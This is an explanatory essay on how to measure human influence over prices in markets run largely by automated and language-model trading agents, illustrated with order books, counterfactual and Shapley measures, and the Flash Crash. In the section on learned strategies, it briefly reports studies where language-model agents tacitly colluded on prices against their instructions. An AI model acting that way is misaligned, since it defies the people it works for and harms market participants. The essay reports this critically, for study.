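# Measuring Whether People Still Influence Outcomes in Markets Run Largely by Automated Agents

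## How a market with people and automated agents sets a price

In most large financial markets, computers now match orders to buy with orders to sell. People enter some of these orders themselves, but many more come from automated agents, meaning software that decides on orders or places them without a person approving each one. A market in which people and automated agents trade with one another is a mixed market. Economists have several ways of estimating how much one group of traders changes prices, and these methods can help show whether people in a mixed market still affect what happens.

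When a saver buys 300 shares of a company through a phone app, several programs may cancel old orders and post new ones within a few milliseconds, leaving the share price a cent and a half higher. To tell whether the saver caused that rise, one has to know how an exchange sets a price.

### A small order book

An exchange keeps a running list of the orders that nobody has yet accepted. Traders call it the limit order book, and more than half of the world's financial markets used one when Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Limit order books*, surveyed the research. A limit order waits in the book at a price that the trader has stated. A market order trades at once, at the best price that the waiting orders offer. Here is a small book, adapted from an example of theirs:

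| Price | Shares that buyers want | Shares that sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| $1.55 | | 400 |
| $1.54 | | 200 |
| $1.53 | | 300 |
| $1.50 | 200 | |
| $1.49 | 100 | |
| $1.48 | 300 | |

The bid is the highest price a waiting buyer will pay, here $1.50, and the ask is the lowest price a waiting seller will accept, here $1.53. The spread is the three-cent gap between them, and the midpoint is the price halfway between them, $1.515. Because the order book has no single price, researchers mostly track the midpoint.

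The saver's market order then buys all 300 shares on offer at $1.53, for $459. The lowest remaining offer is $1.54, so the midpoint has risen by half a cent. The next table compares that purchase with other things that could have happened to the same book.

| Event | Bid | Ask | Midpoint | Shares traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.50 | $1.53 | $1.515 | 0 |
| Market order to buy 300 | $1.50 | $1.54 | $1.52 | 300 |
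| Market order to buy 500 | $1.50 | $1.55 | $1.525 | 500 |
| Market order to sell 400 | $1.48 | $1.53 | $1.505 | 400 |
| New limit order to buy 300 at $1.51 | $1.51 | $1.53 | $1.52 | 0 |
| Seller cancels the 300 offered at $1.53 | $1.50 | $1.54 | $1.52 | 0 |

In the last two rows, a limit order that nobody accepts and a cancellation each raise the midpoint by as much as the saver's purchase did, although no shares change hands. The model in *The price impact of order book events* (Cont, Kukanov and Stoikov, 2010) treats a market order to sell and the cancellation of an equally large order to buy as equivalent, because both shorten the queue of buyers by the same amount. In the paper's data on 50 American stocks from April 2010, the best quotes changed roughly 40 times for every trade.

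The saver's half-cent effect on the midpoint also depended on how many shares other traders were offering. If the sellers at $1.53 had offered 1,000 shares, the purchase would not have moved the ask or the midpoint.

Suppose that, just after the purchase, a program posts a new limit order to buy at $1.52. The bid is now $1.52, the ask is $1.54 and the midpoint is $1.53. Half a cent of the rise came from the saver's order using up the best offer, and the remaining cent came from the program's new bid. Whether the saver also caused that cent depends on why the program posted the bid.

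Lillo's *Order flow and price formation* (2021) gives three explanations of why prices tend to move in the direction of incoming orders. First, purchases may carry private information, and other traders revise their quotes because they infer that the buyer knows something. Second, buyers may be good at forecasting short-term price moves, in which case prices would have risen without them. Lillo quotes the economist Joel Hasbrouck's view that "orders forecast prices" rather than impact them. Third, supply and demand may fluctuate at random, and a purchase moves the price only because it empties part of the order book.

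From the outside, it is hard to tell whether a purchase caused the program to raise its bid or the program was about to raise it anyway, say because a competitor's shares had just jumped. The exchange's log would contain the same purchase, new bid and timestamps in either case.

### Order flow and price discovery

Order flow is purchases minus sales over a period, by convention counted from the side that started each trade. Only one side is counted because every trade has both a buyer and a seller, so total purchases always equal total sales. If traders using market orders bought 900 shares in a minute and sold 500, order flow for that minute was plus 400.

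Under this convention, a trader who posts a limit order to buy at $1.51 and waits adds nothing to order flow, even though the order raised the midpoint. If someone then sells to that trader, the trade is recorded as a sale. Chaboud, Hjalmarsson and Zikes (2020), in *The evolution of price discovery in an electronic market*, faced this problem on EBS, an electronic platform where banks and other firms trade currencies. They built a second measure from changes in the waiting orders. Their records identified the type of trader on each side of a completed trade, but not behind each waiting order, so they could split only the market orders between people and software.

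Order flow matters to economists mainly because of its role in price discovery, the process by which prices come to reflect new information. If an analyst at a fund works out from shipping records that the company in the example is worth $1.60 a share, the fund might buy at $1.53, then at $1.54, then at $1.55. Each purchase removes the cheapest offers. Other traders notice the buying and raise their quotes, and the fund stops when the price gets close to $1.60. The public share price then reflects some of the information in the shipping records, even though the analyst never announced it.

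In the older textbook account, private information reaches prices through trades, while the quotes of professional market makers reflect what is already public. *Price Discovery without Trading* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2019) showed that much private information reaches prices without a trade. If a trader with good news posts a limit order to buy and the price then rises away from it, the order never executes, but it has still helped to push the price up. In the paper's data, which came from Canada's market regulator, market orders made up less than 5 percent of the messages that traders sent to exchanges, and only about 5 percent of limit orders executed. A market order moved the price more than a limit order did, but limit orders were so much more numerous that most price discovery happened through them. Measuring influence by counting trades therefore leaves out most of the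 process.

Market prices affect many decisions outside the market. Atak (2011), in *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets*, a working paper for the British government, described the purpose of financial markets as combining many individual decisions and directing resources to good uses. The link to real investment is clearest when a company sells new shares. To raise $30 million for a factory, it must issue 20 million shares at $1.50 each or 25 million at $1.20, so at the lower price its existing owners give up more of the business. Boards also pay executives partly in shares, so the share price affects executives' income and therefore their goals.

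A price that stays too low for two years may prevent a factory from being built, whereas a half-cent error that vanishes in a second has no such effect. Very short disturbances can still affect ordinary savers by damaging confidence. In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, American shares lost about $800 billion in value within five minutes and recovered nearly all of it within half an hour. Investors then withdrew money from American mutual funds for several months, which the British working paper attributed partly to lost confidence.

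### Who trades, and at what speed

Households decide how much to save, which funds or shares to hold and when to withdraw money. They may revisit those choices every few days or once in a decade. Much of their money is in pension and mutual funds, so a household's decision often reaches the exchange only after a fund manager acts on it.

Fund managers choose which assets to hold and in what amounts, usually over weeks to years. The more a manager buys at once, the worse the price gets, as the small book shows. Lillo identified this effect as the main trading cost for medium and large investors. To reduce it, managers usually carry out one decision as a long series of small orders.

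Execution algorithms do that slicing. *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies by Xia, You and colleagues (2026), describes the simplest kind as spreading an order evenly over time and others as following the market's trading volume. For a manager who wants to buy 390,000 shares by the close, an even schedule over the six and a half hours of the American trading day comes to 1,000 shares a minute. Once the manager has chosen what to buy and how much, the algorithm sets the time, price and exchange for each slice, over a period of seconds to hours.

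Floor brokers do a similar job in person on the trading floor of an exchange, most famously the New York Stock Exchange. They carry out clients' orders with some discretion over timing. Their decisions take seconds or minutes, and they can talk to the people on the other side of a trade.

High-frequency trading firms trade for their own profit. Their programs post, cancel and replace orders within microseconds or milliseconds, and many act as market makers, offering to buy and sell at the same time and earning the spread. People write these programs, set their risk limits and can switch them off, but the orders come too fast for anyone to approve them individually. In 2009 EBS began to require every limit order to stay in the book for at least a quarter of a second. Chaboud and colleagues recounted that it reportedly did so because manual traders complained that quotes disappeared before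 they could accept them.

Agents built on language models are the newest arrivals, and they are much slower than simple rule-based systems. Xia and colleagues put response times at microseconds to milliseconds for rule-based systems, seconds for step-by-step reasoning by a language model, and minutes or hours for planning. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) reported on two fleets that their own laboratory runs in cryptocurrency markets. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded users' real money for 21 days, and each agent chose about every five minutes whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The second fleet traded mostly with simulated money, on schedules from 15 minutes to four hours. Users set sliders for settings such as risk and trading frequency and could describe a strategy in their own words, but the agent picked the trades. Agents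 that decide slowly can still trade close together. On one day in March 2026, 1,544 of the first fleet's agents bought the same token within an hour.

*Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the American broker Robinhood made such agents available to all of its roughly 29 million customers. A customer can tell an agent to buy $200 of Ford stock or leave it much more to decide by asking it to search for opportunities overnight. Customers can cap the amounts and can require the agent to ask before every trade, so that a person again approves each order. More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents under an earlier, more technical version, and by late September agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform.

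### Two simple answers

Figures on automated trading record who sent each order, so they leave out people's decisions about what to trade. The fund manager's 390 slices would all count as automated, though a person chose the share and the amount. Still, the common view that people no longer matter because machines do the trading has obvious facts behind it. By the end of 2017, software stood on at least one side of over 95 percent of the euro-dollar volume on EBS, and the fastest programs act before a person could notice anything to object to. This view is the financial version of gradual disempowerment, a broader theory in which people lose their hold on institutions bit by bit as AI takes over the work.

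People can own the money that agents trade without choosing what it buys. Robinhood's agents trade with customers' savings and on customers' instructions, and customers can take their money back, which supports the view that people decide because they own the money. But in the second of the two cryptocurrency fleets, the platform showed each agent a short list of the day's biggest gainers that stopped at third place. Barton and colleagues estimated that this cut-off alone made agents pick the asset just above it 1.75 times as often as the one just below. The users had not asked for that, and whoever set the length of the list owned none of the money in their accounts. A small amount of money can also sometimes move a price, as the cancelled offer in the small order book showed.

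Data can test both views. If people no longer matter, a market that loses its human traders should set prices as well as it did before. If the owners of the money determine prices, then when households and funds shift their savings, prices should move with those shifts and the change should last for months, whatever the software does in the meantime.

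## What it means to shape an outcome

Both of those tests compare what happened in a market after a person acted with what would have happened, called the counterfactual, if the person had acted differently and everything else had been free to respond. They rely on a definition of influence as the actual outcome minus the counterfactual one.

After the saver bought 300 shares, a program raised its bid to $1.52, and the midpoint ended at $1.53. If the program was reacting to the purchase, the midpoint would have stayed at $1.515 without it, so the saver's influence was a cent and a half. If the program was going to raise its bid anyway, the midpoint would have reached $1.525 without the saver, so the saver's influence was only half a cent. Nobody can observe the same market both with and without the purchase, so every measure of influence has to estimate the missing outcome.

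### Interventions

The usual notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes. In that notation,

influence = Y(do x, B) − Y(do x′, B)

Y is the outcome, such as the midpoint one second later. X is the person's action, x is what the person did, and x′ is the action that replaces it in the comparison. B stands for the circumstances, including what other traders are offering. Pearl's operator "do" means that something outside the system sets the action to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it. If chance plays a part, researchers compare the average of Y under x with its average under x′.

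For the saver, x is buying 300 shares and x′ is placing no order. Immediately after the purchase, before any program reacts, the difference is $1.52 − $1.515, or half a cent.

Woodward and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock set out four conditions for a change to count as an intervention. A researcher might, for example, toss a coin to decide whether the saver's order goes to the exchange. First, the coin alone must decide this, so the saver cannot overrule it. Second, the toss must not affect the price by another route, as it would if the broker told other traders the result. Third, nothing else that moves the price may also determine the toss. Fourth, the toss must not change the price's other causes, except those that the order itself changes. A program can therefore still respond to the order, but a competitor's share price must stay the same whichever way the coin lands.

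### What influence is often confused with

A person can take part in an event without influencing it. When sellers offer 1,000 shares at $1.53, a saver who buys 300 of them trades without moving the midpoint. Counts of who trades, such as the figure of over 95 percent for software on EBS, measure only participation. In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, the AI researcher David Krueger similarly complained that many proposed indicators track how much people use AI but do not distinguish uses that empower them from those that disempower them. Even if everyone has AI write their code, they may still get exactly the programs they want.

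An action can also be correlated with an outcome without influencing it. A barometer falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both. P(storm | reading is low) is therefore higher than P(storm), but P(storm | do(reading is low)) equals P(storm), because pushing the needle down by hand does not cause a storm. Similarly, a fund that buys a company's shares whenever a competitor's share price jumps could be buying just before the shares rise without contributing to the rise.

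The barometer also shows that predicting an outcome is different from influencing it, since it helps forecast weather that it cannot change. Hasbrouck describes traders in a similar position when he remarks that orders forecast prices. Krueger counts losing the ability to predict a system as one sign of disempowerment, but he keeps it separate from losing control. People can also influence an outcome without being able to predict it. The saver, for example, may have set off the program's new bid without knowing that the program existed.

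Responsibility also depends on knowledge and duty. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, describe a doctor whose treatment kills a patient. It seems wrong to blame the doctor if he or she had no way of knowing about the side effect, even though the treatment made the difference. Duty matters when a plant dies because nobody watered it. By the counterfactual definition, the gardener's failure to water it made a difference, and so did the failure of every neighbour who could have done so. People hold only the gardener responsible, because watering was the gardener's job. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviewed a refinement of the definition of cause that takes account of what is normal. The cruder test of whether someone made a difference is more useful for measuring influence in a market, because it does not require anyone to decide first what traders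 ought to do.

### Power and luck

The last confusion is between influencing an outcome and getting what one wants. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) discuss the political theorist Brian Barry's article "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?" Barry defined luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying". Decisiveness is how much that probability rises if you do try. Suppose a shareholder wants a merger that has a 70 percent chance of going ahead if she does nothing and a 75 percent chance if she campaigns for it. Her luck is 70 percent and her decisiveness is 5 percentage points, so most of her chance of success doesn't depend on what she does.

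Decisiveness is the same counterfactual difference, with x as trying, x′ as not trying and Y as success. Barry used "power" more broadly to mean the range of unfavourable circumstances in which an actor would be decisive, or how much opposition the actor could overcome. If the United States wants much the same things as Mexico and rather different things from Costa Rica, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

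Voting theorists draw nearly the same distinction between success, which is getting the result one voted for, and decisiveness, which is casting a vote that changes the result. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) argues that success deserves attention in its own right in judging a voting rule. That seems fair, since people care about results. But a high rate of success is weak evidence of influence when many others want the same thing.

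American politics provides a real case. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) used data on nearly two thousand issues to compare how average citizens, economic elites and interest groups affect policy. After controlling for the other two groups' preferences, it found that average citizens' preferences appeared to have a "near-zero" effect. *When Do the Rich Win* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien) then found that rich and middle-income Americans agreed more than 90 percent of the time, and that when they disagreed, the rich won 53 percent of the time. According to *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, policy matches the preferences of the middle about as often as those of the affluent, which is why the middle does not rebel.

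These findings are compatible because the middle may get most of what it wants, but nearly all of that because of luck in Barry's sense. The high rate of agreement also makes influence hard to estimate, since only the few disputed issues can show whose wishes policy follows. Gilens and Page's result is a correlation with statistical controls, not the result of an intervention, so it could overstate or understate influence. Market researchers also have trouble estimating influence when people and programs buy the same shares for the same reasons.

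### Two traders, one price rise

Suppose Ann and Ben each send a market order to buy 300 shares to the small order book, where sellers offer 300 shares at $1.53, 200 at $1.54 and 400 at $1.55. The outcome of interest is whether the ask rises above $1.53, because another trader's program will sell its holding if it does. The two orders together push the ask to $1.55, but either order alone would have pushed it to $1.54. By the counterfactual definition, Ann and Ben each had an influence of zero, even though the ask would not have moved if neither had ordered. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

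Zero is the right answer if the question is whether Ann's absence would have changed anything. Testing whether the pair mattered means removing both orders, and then the difference is one. Some purposes, such as dividing a bill for damage between Ann and Ben, require individual shares, and there are two well-known ways to calculate them.

One is the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Imagine the participants joining one at a time, record how much each adds on arrival, and average over every possible order of joining. As a formula, participant i's share is

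φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of participants, the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, and v(S) is the outcome that S would produce alone. The fraction is the chance that exactly the members of S have joined before i. Whichever of Ann and Ben joins first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each gets one half. Laruelle and Valenciano recount in *Voting power* that the economist Martin Shubik told Shapley the method also applies to voting rules. A voter's contribution is then 1 if joining turns a losing group into a winning one and 0 otherwise.

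Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the person. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before the outcome depended on any one vote, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six who voted for the winner has a degree of 1. Ann's degree is 1/2, because the outcome would depend on her if Ben's order were cancelled, so k is 1.

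The two methods agree about Ann here, but they would disagree if the program's trigger were $1.54, because the ask would then pass that price only if both traders bought.

| Outcome | Difference if Ann alone is absent | Difference if both are absent | Ann's Shapley value | Ann's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask rises above $1.53 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ask rises above $1.54 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

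Shapley values always add up to the whole effect, but degrees of responsibility need not, because they measure how close each person came to being critical, not each person's share of a total. In the 6–5 election, they add up to 6.

The degree of responsibility also depends on how much detail the model includes. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. If the model includes only who threw, Suzy and Billy are both causes, each with a degree of responsibility of one half. If it also includes whose rock hit, Suzy's degree is still one half, but Billy's is zero. An exchange handles orders one after another, so if Ann's order arrived first, it corresponds to Suzy's rock in the more detailed model.

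Overdetermination can disappear when the outcome is a quantity. The two orders together raise the midpoint by one cent, to $1.525, and either order alone raises it by half a cent. Each trader then has an influence of half a cent, and the two influences add up to the full one-cent increase.

### Offset orders, spectators and vetoes

Next, suppose software offsets every order a person places. He buys 300 shares at $1.53, and within a millisecond a program offers another 300 at the same price. His influence on the midpoint would be half a cent if the program did not respond. Because it does, the midpoint after that millisecond is where it would have been without him. The definition therefore gives him zero influence on the price, which seems right. It still gives him influence on who owns the shares, since he now has 300 more and the seller has 300 fewer.

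A spectator can get what she wants without influencing the outcome. Suppose she owns shares in a company, hopes for a price of $1.60, and watches a fund bid the price up to that level. Her influence is zero, however pleased she is. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) explains that some measures of harm would miss her position, because they check whether a desirable state of the world can still come about, and other agents may be the only ones able to bring it about. To distinguish her from someone with influence, we can ask whether the price would change if her wishes did. If she hoped for $1.40 instead and the price still went to $1.60, she was lucky the first time. If a program was reading her wishes and trading on them, the price would follow her change of mind, and she would have had influence without sending an order.

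An unused veto is harder to classify. Suppose a supervisor can block any of a program's trades but never has. If x′ is "block the trade", the difference is large every time, much as the gardener's inaction made a difference to the plant. If x′ is "have no veto", there may be no difference. But if the program's designers made it cautious because they expected the supervisor to block reckless trades, removing the veto would change what the program does, even though the supervisor has never used it.

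Lukes and Haglund discuss a political version of this. The political scientist Keith Dowding argued that business owners in capitalist democracies often get their way through "systematic luck", meaning that the structure of society gives them what they want without their having to act. He also accepted that politicians might avoid harming business because they fear owners would intervene. Lukes and Haglund reply that owners constrain politicians merely by going about their business, since governments' electoral prospects depend on how owners behave. They also argue that "luck" is the wrong word for an advantage that institutions keep reproducing. The counterfactual definition supports Lukes and Haglund in cases where policy would change if owners could no longer respond, while Dowding's word fits better in cases where policy would stay the same.

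Watching a supervisor who never objects cannot show whether they would object to a bad trade. Krueger suggests sending reviewers examples they ought to flag and seeing whether they do.

### The capacity to influence

The veto shows that a person can have the capacity to change an outcome without exercising it. Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to measure capacity directly. The best-known measure is empowerment, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as how much an agent could reliably and perceptibly influence the world, whether or not it does. In the simplest case the formula is

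empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

A is the agent's action, S′ is the state that the agent later observes, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each action. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between A and S′, which measures, in bits, how much one could learn about the action from the later state. The "max" is the highest value of I(A; S′) over all possible choices of p(a). When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states that the agent can bring about.

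In the small order book, a trader who can do nothing, buy 300 shares, buy 500 or sell 400 can produce four different midpoints, so the trader's empowerment is 2 bits if nobody else reacts. A limit order to buy at $1.51 would be a fifth action, but it produces the same midpoint as buying 300, so it raises empowerment only if the trader can also see the bid and the ask. For the man whose orders are offset by software, every action leads to the same midpoint, so his empowerment is zero. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that this is true whenever all actions lead to the same next state.

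Empowerment does not depend on what anyone wants, so it can be higher for a person who can reach none of their goals than for one who can reach any of them. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, constructed a case in which a person has four possible goals and a robot decides which controls work. Under one policy, the robot blocks all four goals but lets the person flip any one of seven switches, or none, at each of three steps. Eight options at each step give 9 bits of empowerment. Under the other policy, the switches do nothing and the person can reach any of the goals with certainty, but empowerment is only about 3.7 bits. A trading app that offers dozens of display settings but gives users no say over which shares they hold could score well for the same reason.

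POWER, which Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined, brings goals in. It is the average success an agent could achieve across many goals:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state, and R is a goal, written as a score for every state. V(s) is the highest total score under R that the agent could expect from s onward, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later scores count. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent had no control over where it started, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If it can settle permanently in either of two states, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

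"Pursued R perfectly" is a strong assumption. Krueger objects to formal measures of this kind because someone given a remote control for the universe, but not told what the buttons do, is not very powerful. Suppose the remote has 16 buttons, each leading permanently to a different outcome. A user who knows what the buttons do can choose the best outcome and gets 16/17, or about 0.94, on average. A user who has to press at random averages 0.5, the same as with only one button.

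Turner and colleagues also saw this problem, writing that some choice of lottery ticket would win but that it seems wrong to credit the buyer with the power to win. In an appendix, they replaced perfect pursuit with the best plan the agent knows. Their example has five possible endings, two of which are almost impossible to find by trial and error. If the endings are given random scores between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing has a POWER of 0.5. Knowing how to reach the three easy endings raises it to 0.75, and knowing how to reach all five raises it to about 0.83. This deals with Krueger's objection in principle, but it requires finding out what people know.

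In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) build in the same correction from the start. They use a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes, to calculate the probability that a person would attain each goal they might have, discounted for delay. They raise each probability to a power greater than one, add up the results and take the logarithm. With their preferred power of two, four goals that each have an even chance together count as much as one certain goal. The measure depends on having an accurate model of behaviour and a good list of goals.

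A user may also be wrong about what the buttons do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared an interface that worked correctly for two goals with one that swapped them. An observer could infer the person's goal from the results equally well with either interface, but the person succeeded 90 percent of the time with the first and never with the second. They say that none of the quantities they compare is "the amount of control the human exerted". Capacity measures need a model of actions that nobody took. Studies of real markets mostly estimate exercised influence, because price records contain the actions that people and programs took.

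### What every measurement has to state

An estimate of human influence means little unless its author specifies whose influence it measures. "People" in a market could mean one saver, all savers, or everyone who still types in orders by hand. Adding up individual effects can badly understate a group's effect, as when neither Ann nor Ben had any influence individually but together they moved the ask price. Voting theorists call a group that can settle the result together a decisive coalition.

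A study also needs to state the outcome and the time horizon. Ann had no influence on whether the ask passed $1.53, but she had half a cent of influence on the midpoint. The man whose orders are offset by software moved the price for a millisecond, and a study that measured only that millisecond would find that he had influence. Turner and colleagues criticised empowerment partly because it requires an arbitrary choice of horizon. In one of their examples, the empowerment score depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even.

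The replacement, x′, is the easiest part to leave out. The next table compares the saver's purchase of 300 shares, which brought the midpoint to $1.52, with four alternatives. The comparison covers only the effects before anyone else reacts.

| What replaces the saver's purchase | Midpoint with the replacement | Saver's influence |
|---|---|---|
| No order | $1.515 | +0.5 cents |
| A purchase of 500 shares | $1.525 | −0.5 cents |
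| A sale of 400 shares | $1.505 | +1.5 cents |
| Software that buys the same 300 shares | $1.52 | 0 |

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index of disempowerment for people who rely on an AI adviser. The index takes what the person could have attained at the outset with no adviser and subtracts what they can expect to attain with one, judging both by the person's original goals. In a market, the natural way to judge whether the saver's purchase mattered is to compare it with placing no order. Judging whether it mattered that a human made the purchase requires a comparison with what software would have done in the saver's place, and software might well have bought the same 300 shares.

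## Whose decision an automated order carries out

When software buys the saver's 300 shares, it may be following the saver's instruction. A manual order is one that a person enters by hand, and a delegated order is one that software places to carry out a person's instruction or goal. Many people would say that a delegated order is still the person's own. That is easy to accept for the fund manager's 390 slices, but harder for an order placed by an agent told only to make money overnight. One way to compare such cases is to ask which changes in the person's wishes would have changed the order.

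### Five degrees of delegation

| Who or what produces the order | What the person still chooses | Changes in the person's wishes that would change the order |
|---|---|---|
| A person typing it | The share, amount, price and moment | Any, until the person presses the button |
| An algorithm executing a person's decision | The share, the total amount and the algorithm's settings | Wanting another share or amount, or a different setting |
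| Fixed rules written by people | The conditions, and what to do when they hold | Only those that lead someone to rewrite the rules or switch them off |
| A strategy learned from data | The data, the measure of success and the limits | Only those that lead someone to retrain or restrict the program |
| An agent with a broad goal | The money, the goal and any limits | Those that the person mentions and the agent understands |

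If the fund manager buying 390,000 shares had wanted half as many, an even schedule would have halved every slice, to 500 shares a minute. The manager's wishes about price have less influence on the order. If the manager starts to think at noon that the shares are too expensive, the program keeps buying unless its settings include a price limit or someone stops it.

A stop-loss order is a fixed rule that many households use. The saver, who paid $1.53 a share, might tell a broker to sell everything if the price falls to $1.40. The order carries out what the saver wanted on the day they placed it. It will trigger a sale at $1.40 even if the saver has since decided to keep the shares for ten years and forgotten the instruction.

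With a learned strategy, nobody writes the rule. A firm might train a program on past prices and reward it for profit after costs, and the program might learn to sell after a pattern of cancellations that no one at the firm has noticed. Programs can also learn unwelcome behavior. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, cite studies in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, and in which language-model agents tacitly colluded in pricing games even when this went against their instructions. The studies simulated sellers pricing goods rather than traders on an exchange, but the people in charge of trading programs would have the same trouble controlling what their programs do.

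An agent with a broad goal has to work out what its owner wants. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that the owner may be unable to state their preferences fully, and that the agent may misunderstand the ones they do state. The risk grows with the number of things the owner cares about. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout and much else. The agent also has to judge when to act and when to check with the owner.

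By that reasoning, "sell my Ford stock by Friday" is fairly safe to delegate. "Invest my savings well" leaves out how much loss the owner could bear, when they will need the money and which companies they would be ashamed to own. If any of these changes and the owner doesn't tell the agent, the agent's orders stay the same.

### The fund that sold in the Flash Crash

People decided to make the largest sale in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, but an algorithm set its pace. The US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission jointly found that a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. It used an algorithm that aimed to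 sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

The regulators did not name the company. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted that press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. Waddell said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

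An algorithm that sells in proportion to trading volume can speed up its own selling. If it sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, it sells 900 contracts after a minute in which the market trades 10,000. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until a minute's volume reaches 20,000, it sells 1,800, although no new buyers want to hold any. Gary Gensler, who then chaired the futures regulator, said that much of the day's volume came from this kind of trading. The regulator's economists called it "hot potato volume", according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. The investigators found that in one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

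*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it to study the intermediaries between buyers and sellers. High-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, 8 percent of what the fund company intended to sell. In the minutes before the crash, investors who were building up or running down large positions sold, as a group, about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. Most of these contracts went to traders who may have been selling shares at the same time, which would have spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

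As prices fell, the high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices as they had on the three previous days, while the market makers' pattern changed. This is some evidence against the popular claim that fast programs suddenly started behaving differently. The high-frequency traders may still have made the fall worse, since shortly before trading stopped they sold about 2,000 contracts while the price dropped further. Kirilenko and colleagues drew no conclusion about cause from these movements, because prices and traders' holdings affect each other.

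The fund company's decision to sell made a difference to everything the order did, because without it there would have been no order. The company had begun a sale of similar size within the previous twelve months, and the market did not crash. The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun* reported that the algorithm used for that earlier sale took account of price, time and volume. Regulators found that the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, against about 20 minutes on 6 May. This suggests that the algorithm's settings mattered more to the crash than the decision to sell did, but the comparison is rough because the market was already volatile on 6 May and buyers were scarce.

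A person also chose those settings, picking 9 percent and leaving out price and time, so the pace was a human choice in the sense that a fixed rule is. But nobody chose to sell any particular number of contracts at 2:44, and anyone who wanted to stop once the price had fallen by 5 percent would have had to intervene by hand.

At 2:45:28 a safeguard the exchange had programmed in advance stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon afterwards. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by then. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, while the price was rising. The same instruction was running during both the crash and the recovery, so its effect must have depended heavily on who else was willing to buy.

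Falling prices in individual shares triggered many savers' stop-loss orders. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades, many of them based on retail customers' orders, went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. A person had authorised each of those stop-loss sales, but probably very few of those people would have placed the order at that moment.

### How researchers label orders

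Researchers who estimate people's influence on prices from trading records must first sort the orders, and the labels they use record different things.

CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, now requires firms to flag each order as manual or automated. Its guidance treats an order as automated if an execution algorithm manages its submission, so all 75,000 of the fund company's sales would count as automated. The records that show manual currency trading shrinking on EBS use a similar flag. Other datasets record whether a broker was trading for a client or for itself, which identifies whose money was at stake but not who chose the trade.

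Kirilenko and colleagues had no such flags and sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. They counted an account as an intermediary if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash and kept its holdings small compared with its volume. They classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders, and on an average day about 15 of these accounted for 34 percent of all trading. A "Fundamental Seller" traded at least ten contracts in a day and sold more than it bought by at least 15 percent of its volume. The fund company belongs in this group with other long-term investors, although a manual-entry flag would class its orders as automated. The better label depends on whether a study is about how orders are entered or about who wants to own what.

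Public records of American share trades do not show which ones came from households. In *Tracking Retail Investor Activity*, Boehmer, Jones and colleagues (2021) found a way to estimate this from the price. Brokers usually send households' market orders to large dealers called wholesalers, who fill them away from the exchange, often at a price a fraction of a cent better than the best public quote. Institutions' trades were mostly at whole cents, or at half-cents when they traded at the midpoint between the best bid and ask. An off-exchange trade at any other fraction of a cent therefore probably came from a household.

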